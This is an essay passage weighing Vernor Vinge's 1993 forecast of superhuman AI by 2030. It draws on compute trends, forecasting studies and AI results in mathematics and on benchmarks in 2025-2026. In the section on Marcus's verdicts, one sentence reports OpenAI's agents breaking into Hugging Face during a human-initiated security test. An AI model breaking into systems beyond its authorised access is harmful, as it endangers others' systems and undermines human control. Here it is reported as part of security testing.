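Carlsmith pointed out that one reason for the delay is that hardware able to run an AI system may be far too slow to train it. Training means adjusting the system repeatedly until it performs well. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more.

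A computer as fast as the brain would need thirty years to do as much computation as a brain does by the age of thirty. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Roadrunner was as fast as the brain by Carlsmith's middle estimate, but nobody was going to spend thirty years training a system on it. An exaflop machine could do the same amount of computation in 12 days.

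AI systems may also need much more experience than people do. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, trained by playing about five million games of Go against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the large language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Roadrunner would have needed more than 600 years to do that much computation, even at full speed. So hardware parity in 2008 was nowhere near enough to produce GPT-4 by the method its developers used.

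The 1993 argument compared the speeds of computers and brains, and did not consider the total computation used in training. Training partly merges the hardware and software problems, because it turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Moravec's 1974 plan to evolve algorithms came close to this idea. Researchers still had to invent networks that learned well, so McCarthy was right that faster computers alone would not be enough.

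The computation used to train AI models can also grow much faster than chips improve, because developers can buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training computation for the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is a doubling every five or six months, about three times as fast as Moravec's hardware trend. A forecast based only on the price of computing would have missed most of this growth, because much of it came from higher spending.

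Spending cannot rise at that pace indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 figures, reported by ITPro, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, their share of new computing power must rise 1.6-fold a year, unless the runs last longer or use the chips more efficiently. By the end of 2030, that share would be more than six times as large as in late 2026.

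## How the forecast was graded up to the thirty-year mark, 2011 to 2024

By 2011 the fastest supercomputers were well past Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had built a human-level AI. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that the software would take far longer than the hardware. They named Vinge and Kurzweil as futurists who believed increasingly smart machines would soon surpass all human capabilities. Allen and Greaves accepted that this might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

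They were arguing against Kurzweil's timeline, which ends in 2045, but their argument counts even more against Vinge's, because anyone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely by 2045 must think it at least as unlikely by 2030.

### The complexity of the brain

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and researchers could get that software in three ways:

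- They could work out in detail how the brain functions. Allen and Greaves thought this would require brain science to speed up massively, and it had so far advanced irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself.
- They could copy a brain from scans. But a scan is not enough for a working copy, because the builders also have to know how each part behaves, and neuroscientists knew little about that.
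- They could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI research seemed far from this in 2011 and did not appear to be improving exponentially.

Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that a closer look at the brain keeps revealing more variation among its neurons. The brake is almost the reverse of Vinge's runaway, in which each advance brings the next one sooner.

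AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves had no measure of how fast brain science or AI research was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, researchers might still succeed before 2045.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He said he had written the book specifically to answer objections like these, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The complaint is only partly fair, because the book relied on rapid progress in brain scanning, and Allen and Greaves had given a reason why scans would not be enough.

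Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, disputed that reason in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Nobody has yet simulated a whole human brain from a scan, so this part of the dispute is untested.

Researchers then built language models in a way that neither Kurzweil nor his critics had emphasised. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a very large artificial neural network, whose units only loosely resemble neurons, mostly on text. It did not scan a brain or wait for neuroscientists to explain one. Of the three ways to get the software, this is closest to building it from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had doubted largely because AI research looked unpromising in 2011. Kurzweil was right that the brain's complexity need not delay the software, but he had expected researchers to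 develop it by reverse-engineering the brain.

In a comment on *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the machine learning theorist Misha Belkin said he thought his field had "vastly over-estimated" the complexity of human intelligence. If Belkin is right, the complexity brake slows efforts to explain the brain much more than efforts to match what it does. Allen and Greaves could still be right about the date, since their claim concerned human-level AI by 2045 and a fluent language model is not necessarily human-level AI.

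Another critic, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, quoted Vinge's thirty-year claim in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* and questioned his idea that each new mind would create a better one in less time. In a follow-up that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam argued that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a mind that is twice as intelligent faces a task four times as hard for the next doubling. Even working twice as fast, it needs twice as long. Like Hanson's objection in 1998, this argument does not count against Vinge's dates, which concern only the first superhuman mind.

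### The record of earlier forecasts

A forecast that is not yet due can still be compared with similar ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried this with 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. They found that 95 of the predictions gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

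Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. He left dates for superintelligent AI as they were. He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean either a range or a final date.

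On this coding, 34 of the 95 forecasts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed clustered at about the same distance. One common explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away to embarrass him during his career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

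Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through steady work and money, from "insight", meaning new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind, but hardly anyone can predict when a new idea will come. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers are fast enough treats AI as a matter of grind, which they thought was legitimate only if the forecaster had shown that no new insights were needed. Vinge had not shown this. He expected false starts in the software but never estimated how long they would last.

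One of the paper's best-known findings was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

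Armstrong then counted the forecasts again by profession, using an edited version of the data. About 36 per cent of them were for dates 10 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The share was 54 per cent among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47 per cent among futurists and 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The preference for dates about twenty years away mostly remained, but the groups no longer looked alike, though some contained very few people.

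The edited version came from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, and added a few forecasts, for a total of 65. It also replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the last year in which a forecaster thought AI less likely than not, and the first in which he thought it more likely than not. Taking midpoints can date a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than one of AI "in about 100 years", though the two forecasters probably don't mean dates that far apart.

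The medians of AI Impacts' two dates were 2033 and 2037. In the median forecast, AI was about thirty years away, and this distance had changed little between forecasts made before 2000 and those made later. Vinge's "thirty years" was therefore typical, which is a reason to suspect that he chose a customary distance, although he did commit himself to calendar years.

### Whether Vinge was part of a wave of hype

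Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read histories of AI and traced many old forecasts to their original sources. Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field.

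The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. Vinge therefore made his forecast after a period with few others, using a method that a few people were already using. Charles Platt's complaint that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years seems to fit the 1960s better than the 1980s.

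Muehlhauser also found that Good had changed his date. In 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004, just before Vinge's began.

The collection is a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the 65 forecasts to a close-knit group of futurists who came together in the 1990s, many of them on email lists such as the Extropians'. This group had debated Vinge's essay at length in 1998, so his forecast may have partly influenced those of their dates that resemble his. Another 23 forecasts came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

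Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, avoided the sampling problem by analysing five cases closely. These included Kurzweil's 1999 book but not Vinge's essay.

### What happens to a range reduced to one year

The 2012 paper does not show which year Armstrong assigned to Vinge's forecast, and his rules allow several. The midpoint of 2005 and 2030, rounded down, is 2017. "Within thirty years" becomes 2023 if read as a final date, or 2008, the midpoint, if read as a range starting in 1993.

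If Armstrong chose 2017 as the date for Vinge's forecast, the forecast was for 24 years ahead and helps to confirm that people's predictions cluster around twenty years away. If he chose 2023, it falls outside that cluster.

The midpoint is a reasonable guess at the year Vinge thought most central, but a misleading test of his forecast. A forecast coded as 2017 had failed by 2018, when Vinge's range still had more than twelve years left. The data omit the upper limit, which is the only part of the range that can still prove him wrong.

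AI Impacts' method suits Vinge's forecast better. A coder using it would record that he thought superhuman intelligence unlikely before 2005 and likely by 2023, or by 2030 if the coder used only his 2005 to 2030 range. But the method still treats "I'll be surprised" as meaning "less likely than not", and Vinge presumably meant something stronger.

### The charge of wishful timing

Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed in 2007 that people tend to expect marvellous technologies just before they are due to die. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea began when Maes looked up people who had predicted that humans would move their minds into computers. She found that the dates they gave matched their own seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept her data.

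Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In a related count in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, Armstrong assumed that everyone lives to 80 and found 31 forecasts within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 beyond it. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait. If people were fitting AI into their own lives, older forecasters should have expected a shorter wait.

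AI Impacts added that the law might still hold for events that could save someone from death, such as mind uploading or the Singularity. Vinge's forecast is at least partly about such an event. He was born in 1944, so he turned 61 in 2005, when his range began, and would have turned 80 in 2024 and 86 in 2030, when it ends. The table shows the results of both tests for each possible reading of his dates.

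| Reading of Vinge's dates | Year | Distance from 1993 | 16 to 25 years ahead? | Within five years of his turning 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" as a range, reduced to its midpoint | 2008 | 15 years | No | No |
| 2005–2030, reduced to its midpoint | 2017 | 24 years | Yes | No |
| "Within thirty years" as a final date | 2023 | 30 years | No | Yes |
| The end of the range | 2030 | 37 years | No | No |

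Only the 2023 reading fits the charge of wishful timing, so a critic could support or reject the charge by choosing which of Vinge's sentences to quote. The supposed motive also fits him poorly, because he thought superhuman intelligence might lead to human extinction. Vinge died in March 2024, aged 79, almost seven years before the end of his forecast range.

### The thirty years run out

Vinge gave his talk on 30 March 1993, so the thirty-year mark fell on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Counting by calendar years moves it to the end of 2023.

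Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, counts the forecast as a miss. Its entry, *Vernor Vinge*, lists 2023 as the predicted arrival and marks the prediction "closed", explaining that the thirty years ended without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era.

That verdict is right about the body of Vinge's essay, where he said he believed superhuman intelligence would be created within the next thirty years, because it wasn't. But the archive quotes the abstract, where he predicted only that the technological means to create it would exist by 2023. The lack of a superhuman machine doesn't prove that the means were missing.

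In the abstract, Vinge also predicts that the human era will end "shortly after" the means to create superhuman intelligence become available. If they became available only in 2023, the human era would end later still, so its survival to the end of that year is not a separate failed prediction. The entry omits the 2005–2030 range.

The archive Boys Who Cried AI is more careful with Moravec than with Vinge. It also marks Moravec's expectation of humanlike computers by about 2010 as incorrect, but adds that his hardware extrapolation held and only the capability failed to appear. Vinge had made a similar distinction between having the means to create superhuman intelligence and its actual arrival, so the same treatment would have left the claim in his abstract undecided.

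Other writers cited the forecast's full range, or only its end date, instead of 2023. Markoff (2016), in the New York Times, wrote that Vinge had expected machines to attain superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and added that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* gives the forecast as "by 2030". The online essay *The Limits of Perception* describes Vinge as warning that the event could come "as early as 2030", which turns his latest date into his earliest and means that the forecast could not be judged wrong in 2031.

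Old AI forecasts often change as people repeat them. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1970 Life magazine article that quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, but people kept citing the article as evidence of early hype.

Vinge treated 2030 as the deadline. He defended the 2005–2030 range in 2003, 2008 and 2010, long before anyone could accuse him of retreating from 2023, so 2030 is the fair date for judging the forecast as a whole. But his sentence about creation within thirty years still missed its 2023 deadline, and ignoring that would give Vinge the kind of moving deadline that Platt had complained about.

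When 2023 ended without superhuman intelligence, confidence in the range should also have fallen, by an amount that depends on how sure Vinge was. If he began with a 5 per cent chance of an earlier arrival and a 90 per cent chance of arrival within the range, spread evenly over the years, his probability of arrival by the end of 2030 should have fallen from 95 to about 83 per cent. If he had given the range only 65 per cent, it should have fallen from 70 to about 37 per cent. The fall would be steeper still if he had put most of the probability before 2023, as his sentence about the next thirty years suggests.

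This calculation uses only the fact that superhuman intelligence had not arrived. It does not account for GPT-4, which led some people to think that the early dates had been closer to the truth than their own.

Aaronson was one of them, though he discussed Kurzweil's dates, not Vinge's. He had written in *The Singularity Is Far* that he did not share Kurzweil's technological optimism. In 2009 he told Eliezer Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. By December 2023, he thought he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to transform civilisation within a decade. He had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay the same.

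Aaronson still didn't think Kurzweil's method had been sound. He had found the date of 2045 "absurdly precise", and even with hindsight he knew of no principle from which he could have predicted the progress of neural networks. Only the second objection applies to Vinge, who gave a 26-year range. He expected better hardware to lead to superhuman intelligence without knowing how, so even if it arrived in 2029, that would not prove he had good grounds for his dates.

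Developers had, however, made much of their progress by training larger neural networks with more computing power, which Aaronson said neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, progress had depended more on grind than many sceptics had allowed for. This favours forecasters who based their predictions on hardware, although researchers had also needed some insight to design networks that could use it.

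Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a similar conflict in a comment on Aaronson's post. To him, some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than the idea that because some things grow exponentially, others will too. But he wrote that many of the predictions had come true, that Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and that he was leaning more towards Kurzweil's side over time.

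The physicist Mark Srednicki disagreed. He had seen nothing to suggest that superhuman or even human-level AI was anywhere close, and said that ChatGPT had not yet learned to multiply. He proposed testing whether an AI, given only the elementary facts needed, could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

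## Whether the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are superhuman in Vinge's sense

Less than three years after Srednicki complained that ChatGPT had not learned to multiply, a mathematician working with an AI model announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unproved statement about prime numbers. By late 2026, AI systems seemed able to do some mathematics that no person had managed. But Vinge forecast an entity more intelligent than humans, and being better at mathematics may not be enough to qualify.

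### What would count

In his 1993 essay, Vinge set the minimum for superhuman intelligence as a mind equivalent to a human's but faster. His 2010 definition is stricter, requiring beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

A machine with uneven abilities can meet one of the two standards but not the other. Suppose a machine proves theorems better than any mathematician and writes as well as a good journalist, but can't learn a new job as an office trainee can. It fails the 2010 test because of that one weakness. Whether it meets the 1993 standard depends on whether a mind that can't learn a job is still equivalent to a human one.

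People's abilities are uneven too. Someone who is hopeless at mathematics still has a human mind, so the 1993 standard can't require a machine to equal the best person at everything. It does seem to require abilities that nearly everyone has, such as learning from experience. Vinge never explained how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, so applying his wording takes judgement.

### The mathematical results

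Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has passed human ability. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that the equations describing how fluids move can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit. An unreleased OpenAI system produced the proof. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. It was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and people had solved only one of them.

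OpenAI used large numbers of agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the work had three stages:

1. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, another description of fluid motion.
2. About 10,000 agents then worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages.
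3. Another model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each logical step follows from the ones before.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did about 100 years of continuous work. Nobody has ever put that many mathematicians on one problem for four days, so there is no fair human comparison. The system may have succeeded because it produced better ideas than people do, or because so many agents worked without stopping.

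Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though not without controversy, when nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the written paper and the Lean code do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

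On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and kept the results it considered significant, as International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. No mathematician produces results nearly that fast, but on most of the problems the model either failed or produced results OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

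Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. As Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

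Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a low rate, but it includes only the fatal errors that OpenAI found almost immediately. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings, and no outside group appears to have checked the whole collection since.

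One later result did receive an outside check. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after confirming that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But OpenAI had chosen the five, and they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which the company had not released.

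Edward Witten, a mathematician and physicist who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone". He also pointed out that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", people would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was delayed by a shortage of skilled mathematicians and did not require thinking beyond human reach. The second half of the problem, the mass gap, has no comparable earlier work to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. If an AI system solved it soon, that would be stronger evidence of superhuman insight.

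On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with a four-page note. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

Press accounts differ on how far others have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, from 22 November, reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof. Three days later, the same newspaper wrote that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real problem. Both could be true, because Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement is the Riemann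 hypothesis and not something easier.

Some of these claims may turn out to be wrong, but it is very unlikely that all of them are. So AI systems have probably passed the best human mathematicians at finding proofs for at least some well-defined open problems.

### Two benchmarks

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

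The correction makes the two scores hard to compare. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution scores nothing when the answer key is wrong, so the errors may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the full set would be only about 9 per cent on the rest.

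ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general intelligence. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player must work out, and humans can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.50 per cent at the test's launch in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

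The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The higher figure may matter more for Vinge's forecast, because he didn't care whether the intelligence came from the model or from the software around it. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine is superhuman, because people can also solve every environment in the test.

### Where answers are hard to check

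Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can reject wrong answers. A system that finds one correct proof in a thousand attempts is very useful because the proof checker Lean can reject the other 999, whereas a doctor with the same success rate in diagnosis would be dangerous. Vinge described this kind of trial and selection on the 1993 panel.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI systems go from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years at tasks where developers can check the answers and have the systems practice thousands of times. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Smith's blog, Noahpinion. Patel's examples are programming contests and well-defined mathematical problems. His rule barely covers work that has no clear right answer, where the evidence is much weaker.

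In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar result. The comparison is demanding because the judges had already spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The test also covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

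Even within mathematics, results depend heavily on how much computing power a system uses and who picks the problems. A run with a fixed budget solved two of the 68 open Paul Erdős problems in Epoch AI's set. OpenAI had a higher success rate, but it chose its own problems and used an unreleased model, so the two rates don't contradict each other.

Reliability is another weakness. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as high as its tasks can measure reliably. But 50 per cent is a low standard. If a project needs ten tasks in a row to succeed and each has a 50 per cent chance, the whole project succeeds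 about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per task, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and at 99 per cent, about nine times in ten.

People also fail at long tasks, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect to match them. But people often notice a mistake and recover, and this calculation leaves out recovery by people or machines. A fair comparison would need the success rates of both on the same long projects.

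### The verdicts of 2026

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added, "This is the moment," according to Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity*. He doesn't seem to have explained what he meant by "singularity", so it is unclear whether he meant that the event Vinge forecast had happened.

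Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, argued in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman was wrong. Their main reason, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), is that AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter.

Vinge expected self-improvement to follow the creation of superhuman intelligence, so his forecast doesn't require it. The ability to learn while working matters more. A language model can use the information available to it during a task, but it normally doesn't retain what it learned unless its developers train it again or give it notes to read next time. A person who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle in most jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that current systems are equivalent to a human mind, and so to doubt that they meet even the 1993 standard.

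Speed isn't the obstacle, since Patel estimates that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, checked Altman's claim against several definitions. Elon Musk had made similar claims, including one in January. Marcus's reasons differ for each definition:

- **A machine far beyond any human, as Good defined it in 1965.** Marcus used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best human should be able to do. He had drawn it up for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do no more than two.
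- **Technology that grows beyond human control.** People can still switch AI systems off. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, but Marcus pointed out that a human had started the test and that OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place.
- **The merger of people and AI that Kurzweil expects.** Marcus thought this was clearly not here yet, and might take many decades or even centuries.

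The list of ten is a reasonable test of whether a system meets Good's definition or Vinge's 2010 wording. It is too strict for the 1993 standard, since an ordinary person would also fail most tests that require matching the best human. Marcus made his count soon after the podcast, before the mathematical results of the autumn, which might raise the count.

He also predicted that superintelligence would most likely not arrive this decade. This almost contradicts Vinge's forecast, but if the decade ends with 2029, a superintelligent machine built in 2030 would fit both predictions.

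Smith comes closest to judging Vinge's own claim. In November 2026 he cited the 2005–2030 range and expected AI to become superhuman in most domains within "a fairly small number of years", which implies that it wasn't yet. He included robotics, where he thought current methods looked able to succeed. His main evidence is the steady rise of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. That rise is better evidence that AI is heading toward superhuman ability than of when it will get there, because nobody knows what score would count as superhuman in most domains.

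In October, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) republished a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke resembles Charles Platt's complaint about moving deadlines. Quiggin was not assessing whether current AI systems are superhuman in Vinge's sense, and the review mentions Vinge only as someone who popularised the idea of the Singularity.

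Quiggin argued in 2005 that rapid progress in computing was hiding slow progress almost everywhere else. He said that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He noted that the chip industry's plans extended to perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. The fastest supercomputers have improved far more than that since 2008.

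Quiggin's economic argument concerns the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper and elasticity is 1, people buy a thousand times as much and spend the same amount. If elasticity is 1.5, spending rises about 32-fold, and if it is 0.5, spending falls to about a thirty-second. Small differences in elasticity therefore determine whether computing takes over the economy or shrinks within it. Quiggin wrote that elasticity had stayed close to 1 for decades.

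In a November preface to another repost, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) thought it a bit more likely that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected, though he said nobody could tell for sure. He assumed that superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy, so if AI accounted for only a modest share of spending, that would be evidence against their existence. But the first superhuman machine might be expensive or hard to put to use, so Vinge's forecast could come true years before the machine affected the economy.

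The essayist Freddie deBoer also judged a different claim from Vinge's. The writer Katherine Dee had argued that the Singularity was already here, giving the example of looking at 3D images of her unborn children on her phone. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer replied that progress with information had not brought similar progress with physical things. This may be true of daily life, but a superhuman mind could exist in a data centre while kitchens and roads stayed the same.

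Mark Pesce, a technology writer who knew Vinge, took a position in between. Vinge had called Pesce a "Gradualist" for expecting a long approach to the Singularity. In *Peri-singular*, Pesce (2026) described the present as a gradual slide towards being "utterly overwhelmed", and thought Vinge would not have been surprised. This describes the pace of change rather than the machines' intelligence, since people could feel overwhelmed by machines less intelligent than they are.

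| Author | What the author judged | Verdict | How it relates to Vinge's dated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "The singularity", without a clear definition | It is here | Unclear |
| Riemer and Peter | Whether AI can learn as it works and improve itself | Not yet | Learning bears on it; self-improvement does not |
| Marcus | Good's machine, loss of control and Kurzweil's merger | None has arrived | Good's machine is close to Vinge's 2010 wording and stricter than his 1993 wording |
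| Smith | Whether AI is superhuman in most domains | Within a few years | Close to it, but without a firm deadline |
| Quiggin | Kurzweil's book, and whether AI will take over the economy | Probably not, but uncertain | A different claim |
| deBoer | Whether everyday material life has changed | No | A different claim |
| Pesce | How overwhelming change has become | More so every day | A different claim |

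The heads of AI laboratories disagree as well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said the world is in the "foothills" of the Singularity, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismisses the concept, according to *The Singularity Already Happened*. Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell AI, which gives them a reason to make it sound important, and LeCun and Marcus have reputations to protect after years of criticising language models.

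By early December 2026, no AI system had met Vinge's 2010 definition, because a single clear weakness is enough to fail it and current systems have several. His 1993 standard is more open to argument. It required a mind equivalent to a human's, and systems that learn little from experience and struggle with open-ended research probably don't qualify yet. Still, someone who cares mostly about solving hard, well-defined problems could call the best mathematical systems superhuman.

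### People joined to machines

Alpöge's work with Claude looks like the human–computer teamwork that Vinge recommended in 1993. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

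If the proof is correct, Alpöge and Claude did something nobody had managed in the 167 years since Riemann proposed his hypothesis. Vinge's interface route requires the human user to become superhumanly intelligent, and it is harder to say that of Alpöge himself. He typed to a separate system and did not fully understand what it produced. Claude seems to have contributed more of the difficult reasoning than he did, though the choice of approach may have been essential.

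A better test would give the same problems to AI systems alone and to AI systems working with mathematicians. If the mixed teams did much better, this would support Vinge's view that intelligence amplification is the easier route to superhuman intelligence. The AI systems would deserve the credit if the mathematicians added little.

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem resemble Vinge's network route in some ways, because the proof came from a large group exchanging messages. But Vinge imagined a network waking up together with its human users, while OpenAI's agents worked mostly with each other.

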